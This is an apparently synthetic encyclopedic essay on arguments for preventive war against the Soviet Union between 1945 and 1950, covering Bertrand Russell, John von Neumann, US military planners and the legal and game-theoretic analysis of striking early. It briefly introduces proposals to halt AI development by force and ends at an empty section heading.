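# Preventive War Advocacy in the Early Nuclear Age and Proposals to Halt AI Development by Force

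## Preventive war, the atomic monopoly and the argument for striking early

A preventive war is one that a state starts, without facing an imminent attack, to stop a rival from becoming a greater danger later. Between 1945 and 1954, some people in the United States and Britain argued that the United States should fight or threaten such a war against the Soviet Union before the Soviets could match American nuclear power. Some were serving officers and government officials, but the best known were civilians, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann. No American government adopted the idea.

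Since the 2010s some writers on artificial intelligence have argued similarly that, if nothing else works, someone must stop dangerous AI by force, whether through a single decisive act with a powerful AI, airstrikes in support of a treaty, or sabotage between rival states. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. A training run is the long computation, often lasting weeks or months, in which a developer turns data and feedback into a working AI model. A datacenter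 is a building or campus full of computers, and the largest training runs need datacenters big enough to be obvious targets.

### Prevention, preemption and the law

In a preemptive attack, unlike a preventive war, the attacker strikes first because it believes the enemy is about to attack. People have often disputed which term applies. When President George W. Bush sent American forces into Iraq in 2003, he called it preemption, and his critics called it preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, explains why leaders find the distinction hard to maintain. A leader who expects war within ten years, and expects to be weaker by then, may think that war as inevitable as one due tomorrow, and a rival's rearmament can already look to them like an attack under way.

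The same study traces the distinction to a moral judgement. In a true case of preemption war was coming anyway, so nobody chose it over peace, whereas a preventive war is chosen while peace is still possible. An advocate who persuades people that a later war is certain has therefore largely succeeded in making preventive war look like preemption, so that claim needs particular scrutiny.

The United Nations Charter, which fifty states signed in June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test, leaves little room for preventive war or the threat of it. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence, so it also covers a threat to go to war if the other side refuses stated terms. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Articles 39 and 42 allow the Security Council to order military action against a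 threat to the peace.

Most lawyers do not adopt the strict reading of "occurs", which would rule out even a preemptive attack. In a set of principles for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilmshurst (2005) described the right to avert an imminent attack as widely, though not universally, accepted. A United Nations high-level panel set out the usual conditions in 2004: the threatened attack must be imminent, no other means would deflect it, and the response must be proportionate.

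The panel treated preventive war differently, saying that a state with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council. If the Council declined to act, the state would still have time for persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, because the threat was by definition not imminent. The panel objected to states acting alone because of the precedent: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all."

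A minority of states and experts would relax the rule where weapons of mass destruction are involved and the last chance to stop them is about to pass. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), an analysis by the military lawyer Terry Gill, objects that self-defence on those terms would be almost the same as preventive war. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) likewise holds that the Charter has never accommodated a preventive doctrine. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) recounts that after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, international lawyers broadly agreed that the attack was illegal, but many states reacted mildly or supported it.

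The panel's route through the Security Council was never available against the Soviet Union, which was one of the five permanent members with a veto over military action under Article 27 of the UN Charter. Anyone who proposed a preventive war against it was therefore proposing to act outside the Charter.

### From monopoly to mutual danger

The atomic monopoly, when only the United States had atomic bombs, lasted a little over four years. Most of the dates below come from historian David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

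- July 1945: the United States tests the first atomic bomb. In August it drops two on Japan, and two weeks after Hiroshima Stalin turns the small Soviet project into a crash programme.
- 1946: talks at the United Nations on international control of atomic energy begin, and fail.
- 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first bomb, twenty months behind its own target but several years before the CIA thought probable.
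- April 1950: NSC-68, a policy paper for President Truman, warns that the Soviet Union will be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack on the United States within four or five years.
- 1 November 1952: the United States tests a hydrogen device with a yield of 10 megatons.
- August 1953: the Soviet Union tests an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb.
- Spring 1954: an American device yields 15 megatons, more than a thousand times the Hiroshima bomb.
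- November 1955: a Soviet test shows that it, too, can build the full hydrogen bomb.

The United States at first kept its advantage after its monopoly ended. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1949, or for a third until late December. People who wanted early action were more concerned with the date in NSC-68, around 1954 or 1955, when Soviet bombers might do terrible damage to American cities. This is part of why the argument for striking early continued for several years after the Soviet test.

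The monopoly did not assure an easy victory either. In May 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that even if American bombers hit seventy Soviet cities with atomic weapons, the bombing alone would not make the Soviets surrender. The war plan that the chiefs approved that December assumed that bombing would not stop the Soviet armies, that the Western allies were too weak to hold Western Europe, and that they would have to fight their way back from Britain and North Africa as they had against Germany. Striking early might have spared American cities, but on the plan's assumptions it would not have kept Soviet armies out of Paris and Brussels.

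### The argument as a formula

The closing-window argument is that a state should use force soon, before it loses the advantage that would keep its losses low. Let c be the loss from striking now, s the chance that the strike works, q the chance that waiting ends in catastrophe, and L the loss from that catastrophe.

A state that waits has an expected loss of q × L. A state that strikes pays c for certain. If the strike works, the later danger is gone. If it fails, and the failure leaves the later risk unchanged, the state still faces q × L. The expected loss from striking is therefore c + (1 − s) × q × L, and this is the smaller of the two only when

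c < s × q × L.

Suppose, for illustration only, that a strike would kill 20 million people on all sides (c), the catastrophe would kill 100 million (L), and the strike has an even chance of preventing it (s = 0.5). Striking then leads to fewer expected deaths only if q, the chance of catastrophe without a strike, is above 0.4. Someone who puts q at 0.9 expects 90 million deaths from waiting and 65 million from striking, and will favour the strike. Someone who puts it at 0.3 expects 30 million from waiting and 35 million from striking, and will not. They may agree about the bomb, the bombers and the value of a life, but they disagree about how another government will behave, and neither can test that forecast.

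The result is also fragile because the formula assumes a single strike that causes no deaths beyond c. A bombed programme can start again, so the attacker may have to strike again, and a strike may also spread into a war with other states. If w is the chance of a wider war and W the extra deaths it would bring, the condition becomes c + w × W < s × q × L. The table keeps s at 0.5 and L at 100 million.

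| Change to the example | Total cost of striking | q needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | above 0.4 |
| Two strikes | 40 million | above 0.8 |
| Three strikes | 60 million | no value is enough |
| One strike, with a 10% chance of a wider war that kills 100 million more | 30 million | above 0.6 |
| One strike, with a 30% chance of that wider war | 50 million | no value is enough |

If anything, the rows with repeated strikes overstate the case for striking, because they hold the overall chance of success at one half even though a campaign of three strikes fails if any one of them does. A failed strike can also make the later catastrophe more likely by convincing the victim that it needs the weapon and will one day have to use it. When q is 0.5, the original condition favours striking, with 45 million expected deaths against 50 million without a strike. If failure raises the later risk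 to 0.8, expected deaths from striking rise to 60 million, and the condition no longer favours it.

As the rival arms, a strike does more harm (c rises) and is less likely to work (s falls). If c in the example rises to 60 million within five years, no forecast, however bad, will justify striking then. This gives the closing-window argument its force and its advocates their urgency, because a government that puts off the decision may find that striking is no longer a reasonable option. But waiting also has benefits. Governments learn about a rival by watching it, leaders die, and treaties that were out of reach become possible. A government that strikes learns much less, and the Office of Net Assessment study points out that removing a threat may also destroy the evidence that there was one.

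q should also be the chance of catastrophe under the best peaceful policy available, since a government that forgoes war can still deter, negotiate and arm. A high q that assumes the only alternative to war is doing nothing will overstate the case for war. The United Nations panel's guidelines for the Security Council similarly require that peaceful options have no reasonable prospect of success, and that the consequences of acting are not likely to be worse than those of inaction. The second requirement is close to the inequality in words.

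### Why a coming shift in power can lead to war

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that states can still fail to reach one because of a commitment problem. Suppose one state is strong today and its rival will be stronger tomorrow. The rival could try to avoid war by promising not to exploit its future strength, but no authority can enforce the promise, and once the rival is stronger it will have every reason to demand more. Even if it conceded everything now in dispute, that might not make up for the years of worse terms to come. If it doesn't, the declining state attacks while its odds are good. This can happen even when neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism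 behind preemptive attacks, because a state that passes up the advantage of striking first hands that advantage to its opponent.

In Powell's version, let d be the share of the disputed benefits that war would destroy, and Δ the coming rise in the rival's chance of winning. For states that care enough about the future, war is better than accommodation when Δ × (1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, it is the better choice only when the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than one. The model fits the monopoly years only loosely, since it does not separate damage to the attacker from damage to the victim. But it may help explain why hydrogen bombs on both sides weakened the case for war even as they made the rival more frightening.

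In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a future attack. The loss L can therefore be life under another power's terms, even without physical destruction. Rendall and colleagues raise this possibility for AI, where a sudden jump to superintelligence might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

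By the same reasoning, a rising state may give up or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked, if it can do so reliably. International control of atomic energy would have been roughly this kind of bargain if the 1946 talks had produced an agreement that either side could trust.

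## Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann on war with the Soviet Union

Bertrand Russell started writing about the atomic bomb three days after Hiroshima. He was 73, a philosopher and logician who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War but had supported the war against Hitler. In that first article, *The Atomic Bomb* (Russell, 1945), he argued that either war or civilisation must end, and that ending war would take an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. He expected both Washington and Moscow to refuse. He also described a course he called "less Utopian and less desirable", in which the Americans would use their temporary lead to insist that every country except the United States and its close allies disarm. This might take one or two wars, but he thought they would be brief. He feared that respect for international justice would hold the Americans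 back.

Two weeks later, in a letter to his friend Gamel Brenan, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". By October he was advocating something close to it in "Humanity's Last Chance", an article for the British magazine *Cavalcade*. He proposed a confederation of nations that the Soviet Union would have to join. If it still refused after time for "mature consideration", war would be justified, and "a *casus belli* would not be difficult to find."

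Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, lists the conditions that Russell set in that article for a war by the confederation. Persuasion must have failed, the war must be winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government must be democratic, and its purpose must be to make later wars less likely. A state that joined would lose the right to arm itself and make war, but could keep its own form of government, including socialism.

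Russell repeated the argument in articles and speeches for the next three years. In outline it runs as follows.

1. A war in which both sides have atomic bombs will destroy every large city on both sides.
2. Sovereign states that keep their own armies will sooner or later fight such a war.
3. Only a world authority that alone holds the bombs can prevent it.
4. The Soviet Union will not join if the West merely invites it.
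5. While only the United States has the bomb, the Soviet government will probably give way to a threat, and if it does not, the war will be short.
6. The West should therefore form an alliance, demand that the Soviet Union join, and go to war if it refuses.

Russell defended the fourth step by analogy with the appeasement of Hitler, which he had supported on pacifist grounds and had come to think a mistake. In "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War" (1946), he argued that each concession invites a larger demand, until one demand is intolerable and war comes anyway. In a covering letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which printed the article that October, Russell (1946) mentioned that five American periodicals had already turned it down.

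### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered something close to the authority Russell wanted. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American delegate to the United Nations talks on atomic energy, presented a plan based on a report by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They had proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to control atomic energy everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union would promise never to build any. Baruch added compulsory inspection, "swift and sure" punishment for violators, and a rule that no great power could veto the punishment.

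Soviet leaders objected that they would have to open their country to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, and they wanted the weapons banned first. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted that December but did not reach the unanimity it needed.

In 1945 Russell had called his own scheme Utopian because the United States would not give up its sovereignty. Once Washington had offered to give up the bomb under the Baruch Plan, he could blame Moscow alone, and he did so in a lecture in Amsterdam in October 1947, according to Papers Past's *Europe's Fate in New War*, a press report of the time. Later in life he said he had adopted his policy of threats because the Soviets rejected the plan. That cannot have been the original reason, because the ultimatum in *Cavalcade* came eight months before Baruch presented the plan.

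### From confidence to doubt

At first Russell expected the threat to work, but he became less sure during 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February and the start of the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The table, drawn mostly from Perkins's survey, shows how his proposals and forecasts changed.

| Date and place | What he proposed | Whether Moscow would yield |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945, *Cavalcade* | An ultimatum to join a confederation | No estimate |
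| December 1947, speech to the Royal Empire Society | An alliance that tells Russia to join or face war | "I am inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce" |
| March 1948, *The New Leader* | The same threat | "No opinion" |
| May 1948, private letter | The threat, preferably once Western Europe is stronger | Not without war |
| June 1948, *Dagens Nyheter* | An invitation to join, and stronger defences | Refusal "all too likely" |
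| November 1948, talk at Westminster School | A stronger Western alliance | He hopes the Russians will see that they cannot win a war |
| September 1949, *The New Leader* | Insisting on control, "even to the point of war, if necessary" | Probably, once Western strength is obvious |

The private letter is the harshest of these texts. Russell (1948), writing to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in California, accepted that Soviet armies might overrun Western Europe and that most of its educated people might die in labour camps. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. He did not think the Russians would yield without war, but he hoped he was wrong.

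The talk at Westminster School, a private school in London, did more harm to his reputation. An audience member asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war. Russell replied that *if* Soviet policy did not change, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, fight afterwards with frightful losses, or submit. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear. Newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic war. Nigel Lawson, a pupil who later became chancellor of the exchequer, remembered it that way half a century later.

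### Was it preventive war?

Perkins separates three things that an advocate of preventive war might mean.

- An unconditional attack: the West should go to war soon, whatever the Soviet Union does.
- A conditional threat that the speaker expects to succeed: the West should go to war unless the Soviet Union accepts international control, and it probably will accept.
- A conditional threat that the speaker expects to fail: the terms are the same, but the Soviet Union will probably refuse.

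On this reading, Russell never advocated an unconditional attack. From 1945 to 1947 he publicly advocated a threat that he expected to succeed, and he supported one that he expected to lead to war only in the letter to Marseille. Perkins thinks the expectation matters morally, because a person who believes a policy will avoid war is less to blame than one who believes it will cause war.

Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, called Russell's *Cavalcade* article "a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war". The ultimatum Russell proposed demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty, and Lackey thought such terms almost erased the difference between a threat and an attack. Lackey (1996) went further in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*. He imagined a killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets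 in a pink polka-dot dress, and who is no less wicked for believing that he is unlikely to meet one. If probability matters at all, Lackey argued, what matters is the real probability and not what the adviser believes it to be, so an adviser has a duty to find it out before recommending threats.

In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz defends Russell on other grounds. He compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, unlike a prosecutor who asks for it after the verdict because he wants it carried out. Blitz argues that Russell likewise used the threat of war to try to bring atomic weapons under control. He gives little weight to the odds of success, since Russell still preferred peace even when he thought it unlikely.

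Lackey's killer is a poor comparison in one respect, because a threatened government, unlike the killer's victims, knows the condition and can save itself by meeting it. But Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, his reply to Blitz, points out that Blitz's defence also has a gap. Blitz had written that if Russia refused, the West should "conditionally threaten war", as if a threat were the worst that could follow, whereas Russell meant that the West should then fight. In *Reply to Ray Perkins on Russell's Conditional Threat of War*, Blitz suggests that a refusal need not lead to war automatically, because the West could decide separately whether to attack. That would make the policy safer but the threat weaker, since Stalin could refuse and wait for the West's decision.

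Lackey had already pointed out that a threat would move Stalin only if he believed it, and that he might believe it only if President Truman had publicly and irrevocably committed himself to war. Russell's advice therefore amounted to "either ineffective bluffs or murderous commitments."

If the Soviet Union had refused, the resulting war would have been preventive, even though the Soviets could have avoided it by accepting the terms. So Russell is most fairly described as having publicly recommended a conditional threat of preventive war, not an immediate attack. How reckless this was depends partly on how likely the Soviets were to accept. A threat with a 90% chance of acceptance carries a tenth of the war's expected deaths, compared with nine-tenths if the chance is only 10%. Perkins is right that Russell's hopes bear on his guilt, though Lackey is also right that those hopes would not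 have helped the people of Moscow if war had come.

### Denials, admissions and disarmament

Eight days after the Westminster School talk, Russell denied in *The Observer* that he had urged immediate war. In his 1950 Nobel Prize lecture, he joked that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day in a pool with mechanical sharks. In 1951 he admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might get the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention".

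In October 1954, Marseille published the letter. Asked by the BBC in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell said that it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it". He said he had meant to press Russia to accept the Baruch Plan, and that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." He also said that he had completely forgotten his old view when he denied holding it in 1953. In his autobiography he mentioned only the letter and the school talk, not the articles and speeches of 1945 to 1947.

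Ronald Clark, one of Russell's biographers, considered all this a cover-up. Perkins thinks the early denials were accurate, because Russell was denying that he had urged an unconditional attack, and that he later obscured the record to draw attention away from the letter to Marseille. Blitz thinks Russell, old and tired of the question, confused two positions. Russell is unlikely to have forgotten the whole policy by 1953, since he had described it in print two years earlier. Any explanation of his motive is a guess, and his writings from the 1940s are better evidence of his views than what he later said about them.

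Russell gave up the policy as the weapons changed. For a time after the Soviet test he supported an American hydrogen bomb as a deterrent. The tests of 1954 convinced him that neither side could carry out a threat of war without destroying itself, and that December he gave a radio broadcast about the danger, "Man's Peril". The *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned of "universal death" and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Russell still wanted world government, but he now regarded the arms race as the obstacle to it. In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) he compared the two powers to youths playing Chicken, a game in which they drive straight at each other until one swerves. Lackey found no earlier use of the comparison in the major books on nuclear strategy.

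### Einstein's alternative

Albert Einstein also wanted a world government and believed that a few wars are justified, but he would not use threats to bring that government about. In *Atomic War or Peace*, Einstein (1947) proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, founding the organisation without it, with the aim of bringing it in later.

That November Einstein asked Russell to change an article on the subject, marking the passages he objected to. Russell would not make the main changes. In his reply, Russell (1947) wrote that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia. He thought any attempt at conciliation useless. He said he had held this view of the Soviet government since visiting the country in 1920.

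Blitz sides with Russell on one point, arguing that a partial union that put off the Soviet problem might not have persuaded any state to give up much sovereignty, because states had accepted the League of Nations and the United Nations only after world wars. Einstein's plan would also not have stopped the Soviet bomb. But Blitz does not mention that the plan had the advantage of not depending on a correct forecast of Stalin's behaviour. If the Russians had refused Einstein's invitation, the other countries would have had a smaller union than they wanted, while refusing Russell's would have meant war.

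### What von Neumann is known to have thought

John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician, had more influence on American policy than Russell did. He helped design the plutonium bomb, his work on computers sped up the development of the hydrogen bomb, and in 1955 he joined the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. He also helped found game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

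John von Neumann is famous for saying of bombing the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" If the answer was five o'clock today, he asked, why not one o'clock? The source is Blair's *Passing of a Great Mind*, an obituary that *Life* magazine published on 25 February 1957, about two weeks after von Neumann died. Blair wrote that von Neumann was saying this in 1950, but did not name a listener or an occasion. Steve Heims took the quotation from Blair for a biography, and William Poundstone took it from Heims for his book *Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a short review of Poundstone's book in American Heritage, incorrectly says that *Life* quoted von Neumann in 1950, when he was alive and could have objected.

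The remark is a journalist's secondhand report, printed after von Neumann's death. It may still be accurate, since Blair described a settled opinion as well as a joke. He wrote that von Neumann thought world government was inevitable but impossible while Soviet Communism ruled half the world, and that he was one of the few scientists to favour preventive war. This is very close to Russell's argument, but without the offer of terms to the Soviet Union. However, an essay carried by the history site Bunk notes that von Neumann enjoyed provoking people and may have made the remark for effect.

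Von Neumann's own words are milder than the remark attributed to him, but still hostile to the Soviet Union. In November 1951 he wrote to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war, so the United States should arm as fast as it could. At the 1954 hearing on the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, he testified that he had regarded Russia as an enemy throughout the Second World War, and the alliance with it as a lucky accident. A year later he told a Senate committee that he was violently anti-Communist and more militaristic than most people. These statements make it believable that he favoured an attack in 1950, but they do not prove it.

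Von Neumann's tone had changed by the time he wrote *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He warned that, given the explosives people would have by 1980, "the globe is dangerously small, its political units dangerously unstable." He offered no single remedy and put his hope in patience and a long series of small, correct decisions.

### Did game theory recommend a first strike?

Much of von Neumann's view would have had to come from something other than calculation, though many people have assumed he reached it that way. As a small example, suppose that American losses, in arbitrary units, depend on what each side does.

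| | Soviet Union waits | Soviet Union strikes |
|---|---|---|
| United States waits | 0 | 100 |
| United States strikes | 30 | 60 |

If r is the chance that the Soviet Union will strike, waiting has an expected loss of 100r, and striking has an expected loss of 30(1 − r) + 60r, or 30 + 30r. Striking is better only when r is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Two people who agree on the mathematics and every number in the table will therefore choose differently if one thinks war nearly certain and the other thinks it unlikely, and game theory provides no way to estimate r.

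Choosing the option with the less terrible worst case favors a first strike without an estimate of r. In the table, striking loses at most 60, while waiting can lose 100. Von Neumann proved the central theorem about this kind of reasoning in 1928, but only for games in which one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. A nuclear war would have been a disaster for both countries, so the theorem does not apply.

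The essay on Bunk attributes von Neumann's recommendation to game theory, but says that he already thought a full-scale war was imminent. If he did, his recommendation rested mainly on that belief, and his argument was closer to one for preemption than for preventive war. Russell reached a similar policy without game theory.

### How good were their premises?

Both men were confident that war was coming and kept saying so after the Soviet Union had the bomb. In 1952 Russell put the chances of war at six to four. He had listed six possible futures in an article for *Horizon* in April 1948. The one he ranked best was a peaceful division of the world into two zones, which is roughly what happened over the next four decades. He thought it unlikely because he believed Soviet talk of coexistence was insincere.

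In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan made a better forecast. He argued that Soviet leaders were in no hurry, because their ideology led them to expect to win in the end, and that the West could contain Soviet expansion patiently, without a war. Blitz considers it a weakness in Russell's case that Russell never answered Kennan or even seemed to know of him.

Kennan's article is also relevant to whether the threat would have worked. He warned that public threats can leave a government unable to back down, even when backing down would be sensible. Russell's speeches gave a small sample of the likely Soviet reaction. A Foreign Office letter of November 1947 in the Russell Archives reports that his talks in the Low Countries had "stirred up a hornet's nest in Moscow", and encloses a Soviet newspaper attack headed "A Philosopher Bomb-Thrower". This does not show what Stalin would have done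 under a real ultimatum, but Russell had no good evidence on that either. Lackey suspects that the ultimatum alone might have led Soviet armies to occupy Western Europe.

The premise of a quick victory was wrong. By Lackey's figures, the United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, thirteen in 1947, and at most fifty in 1948. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of the American strategic bomber force failed to take off. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one bomber completed its mission as planned. Russell could not have known the size of the stockpile, because it was a closely guarded secret.

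In the letter to Marseille, Russell reported that professional strategists had told him neither air power nor atomic bombs could yet stop the Russians from reaching the English Channel. Six months later, at Westminster School, he said that a war fought before the Soviet Union had the bomb would end "fairly swiftly". When someone asked how he knew, he said that people who knew had told him.

The strategists had also told Russell that it would be better to wait, because in a few years the West would be stronger and the Russians would still have no atomic bombs. He passed this on in May 1948 as the view of "the best experts". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than sixteen months later.

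## American officers and officials who argued for preventive war, 1945 to 1950

Some American officers made a case similar to Russell's in classified memoranda, service journals and talks at war colleges, but most avoided the phrase "preventive war". In *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the historian and Army officer Gentile (2000) attributes this to the American ideal of never attacking first, which made leaders cryptic when they recommended doing so. Their caution makes it hard to distinguish those who wanted to start a war from those who only wanted to be ready for one.

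### Plans for fighting a war

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, had a series of plans for war with the Soviet Union. Their planners expected the war to be total and built each plan around a quick atomic air offensive against Soviet industry. In Pincher, drafted in 1946, bombers would attack from Britain, Egypt and India while the Navy blockaded the Soviet Union and the United States mobilised for an invasion. Broiler, from November 1947, kept the bombing but called for smaller forces. Crankshaft, from 1948, discussed bombing the Soviet people to break their will, but the planners decided against it because they did not understand how bombing would have that effect.

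The planners generally assumed that the Soviet Union would attack first. The historian Phillip Meilinger, in *The Early War Plans* (Air & Space Forces Association, 2012), describes the plan Pincher as a response to Soviet invasions of the Middle East and Western Europe, and the 1948 plan Halfmoon as a response to an invasion of Europe. Trojan, the 1949 version of Halfmoon, called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 industrial centres, including eight on Moscow and seven on Leningrad. The first 25 would fall on the ninth day of the war.

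A government can plan an attack without intending to start a war. On 25 June 1950, the day North Korea invaded the South, President Truman asked whether the Air Force could knock out the Soviet air bases in the Far East. General Hoyt Vandenberg, its chief of staff, said that it could, given time and atomic weapons. Truman told the Air Force to draw up plans to "wipe out" the bases but to take no action, according to Meilinger's *Hoyt S. Vandenberg, the life of a general* (1989). Later in the Korean War, two American pilots strayed into Soviet territory and attacked an airfield by mistake. Vandenberg ordered both pilots court-martialed and their commander removed.

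Gentile draws this line less firmly. He disputes the historian Russell Weigley's view that American leaders adopted deterrence as their policy after August 1945. Gentile argues that the planners cared first about winning a war, and that preventive war fit well with their ideas about air power. He has good evidence that they planned to win, but planning to win a war that the enemy starts is not evidence of wanting to start one. Trojan also addressed deterrence. It called for leaving the Soviets in no doubt that the United States would use the bomb, because otherwise the Kremlin might "miscalculate and start the war we are trying so hard to avert."

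Gentile makes a stronger case that striking first was tempting. Nobody had a complete defence against bombers, so the surest way to stop them was to destroy them on their airfields, which favoured whichever side attacked first.

### The Crossroads report

The clearest official proposal to change the rules came from the board that evaluated Operation Crossroads for the Joint Chiefs. In that operation, the United States set off two atomic bombs among a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946. Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, headed the board, which included several senior officers.

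In their final report of December 1947, as Gentile quotes it, the board's members wrote that atomic bombs, used with biological and chemical weapons, could "depopulate vast areas of the earth's surface". They argued that because an enemy with these weapons could strike by surprise, the United States had to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". They wrote that offensive measures would be "the only generally effective means of defense", and that the country had to be ready to use them before a potential enemy could do it significant damage.

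The Joint Chiefs did not argue against changing the policy on striking first, and agreed that the President should consider it. When they sent him the report, they put brackets around the paragraphs on the subject and acknowledged in a covering letter that the decision was political and his to make.

In a letter of his own, James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, explained that the bracketed passages called for a law to redefine aggression and "incipient attack". The law would require the President, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent or hinder an atomic attack on the United States. Gentile regards the word "retaliation" as a hedge, since nobody can retaliate for an attack that has not happened, unless the war has in some sense already begun.

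Whether the board was proposing preventive war depends on the meaning of "incipient attack," which Congress never defined. If the term had covered only loaded bombers about to take off, the law would have required only a preemptive attack, but if it had covered a rival's work on an atomic bomb, the law would have made preventive war a presidential duty. The board's demand to rethink what counted as aggression suggests it meant more than preemption, because the traditional view already allowed a strike on an enemy about to attack. The Joint Chiefs only asked Truman to consider the proposal, and it never became official policy.

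### General Groves's memorandum

In a memorandum of early 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, raised the possibility of destroying other countries' atomic programmes. The memorandum appears in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a collection of official papers.

An attack of that kind is more limited than the total war in the Joint Chiefs' plans, because it is meant to stop a weapons programme rather than defeat a state. But it is still preventive if it comes before the other country has a bomb to use.

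In 1945 Groves expected the Soviets to need twenty years to build a bomb, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. They needed four. An official who accepted his forecast had no reason to hurry, and acting on his memorandum would have required knowing where the Soviet programme was and how far it had got.

The Joint Chiefs consulted Groves early in 1946 for their own paper and came to a milder conclusion. The State Department has also published this paper. The Chiefs knew of no inspection system that could reliably stop a country with an atomic industry from making bombs, and they thought the United States, with its centralised industries, was especially vulnerable to them. They still wanted every effort towards international control to continue, because they were certain the alternative was an arms race.

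### How advocates recast attack as defence

Orvil Anderson, an Air Force general, made the fullest argument that a first strike would be self-defence. He was the main author of a 1947 volume of the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of what bombing had achieved in the Second World War. After praising the air campaign against Japan, he wrote that an enemy commits "an overt act of war" when it "builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". He concluded that destroying that force before the enemy could use it was "defensive action and not aggression."

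Anderson argued for this position in his lectures at the Air War College, which he ran from 1947. He told officers that most of the planes in a strategic attack would reach their targets, so defenders could save their cities only by destroying the enemy's means of producing air power. Because this was the only defence, he concluded that it could not count as aggression.

Anderson's definition depends on the word "intended". Every great power builds forces that could destroy a rival, and outsiders can count bombers much more easily than they can read intentions. In 1947 American planners were choosing Soviet cities and factories to bomb, so a Soviet general could have used the same definition to call an attack on the United States defensive. Many American officers expected the Soviets to open a war with a surprise attack on American cities, which Gentile calls "reverse-preventive war". They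 used that expectation to argue that the United States should be ready to strike first.

General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, also saw a reason to reconsider the national attitude to preventive war. In a letter to Vandenberg, he worried about how long it would take to launch an atomic strike once war broke out. He objected to the term itself. "It would not be a preventive war," he wrote, "because we are already at war."

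Kenney's successor, Curtis LeMay, was more careful. He told a meeting of commanders that he did not mean the United States should attack Russia tomorrow, but that a man facing someone with a baseball bat need not wait to be hit before he strikes. LeMay was describing preemption, a response to an attack already under way. Anderson's argument would have justified striking an enemy that was still acquiring weapons, if it meant harm.

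The Air Force's professional journal brought the argument to a wider military audience. In 1947 Dale Smith proposed sending bombers on one-way missions over the Soviet Union, and revised an old saying to make the best defence "the first offense in force." A year later Colonel Matthew Deichelmann wrote that the public should be "enlightened" about atomic warfare so that the country's leaders would have the power to act against an enemy preparing to attack.

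Some Navy and Army officers made similar arguments. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had worked on the Crossroads evaluation, strongly recommended a preventive war with atomic weapons in a classified memorandum of April 1948. Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer of the Army staff warned the National War College in January 1947 that within a few years the Soviets would have atomic weapons and could inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. His warning covered half of the closing-window argument, the danger of waiting.

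### Matthews and Anderson in 1950

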